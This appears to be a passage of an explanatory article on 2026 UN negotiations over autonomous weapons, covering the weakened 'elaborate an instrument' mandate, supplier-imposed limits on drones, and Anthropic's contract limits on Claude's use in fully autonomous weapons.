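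Governments could agree partly because the draft's wording on human judgement and control is broad. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that such references create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The ICRC (2026) was still asking for an explicit ban on weapons that target people as the final session began.

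### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The UN convention's member states met in November to decide what to do with the report. At the start of the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so one objection was enough to stop the proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections, as Jurist reports.

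Løvold describes how the majority gave way during the last night. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering the wording "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were gone.

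Losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than losing "negotiate". The ICRC and the UN secretary-general had used the phrase in their joint appeal, and without it governments have not agreed that the future text should forbid anything. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the text, and the text's legal force is still undecided.

The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, since the need for consensus ruled out an immediate mandate for a treaty. That is a fair description of what the conference could achieve. But Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, which is enough to write a treaty in another forum.

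### Limits that suppliers set

Manufacturers and their customers often control weapons more tightly than any of these rules demand. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as supervised, with an operator "on the loop". But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said an operator still had to approve each attack, which is a stricter control than supervision. This restriction depends on the drone's design and operating procedures, either of which could change without a change in the law.

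Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where radio control is impossible. Both sides faced jamming, but Ukraine kept more human control in its raid on Russian airfields that June. Operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens, while software helped each drone steer and rank targets if it lost its signal.

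Suppliers of general-purpose AI can also set limits by contract. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop contract limits on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The resulting dispute with the Pentagon also covered other subjects. A supplier has a reasonable case for such a limit if it knows its software is not reliable enough to choose whom to attack. A defence ministry can fairly answer that governments, not companies, should decide which lawful weapons an army may use.

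A contractual ban on "full autonomy" is much narrower than denied autonomy. In American usage, the term generally means that no person selects the target or supervises the attack. Such a ban, read this way, would still allow a weapon that attacks unless a supervisor objects and one that picks a target and waits for approval, both of which denied autonomy forbids.

The limit also covers only one company's software. A Harpy can find radars without a model like Claude, and an army that needs image recognition can buy it from another firm or write its own. A denied-autonomy rule would apply to all these weapons, whoever supplied the software.

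An army could still use AI to suggest targets to an officer under either the contract limit or denied autonomy. Sputnik repeats earlier media reports that American planners used the Maven Smart System, running on Claude, to select targets for operations against Iran. A limit on fully autonomous weapons would not apply if people made the final choice and started each attack, however little time they had to check the suggested targets.
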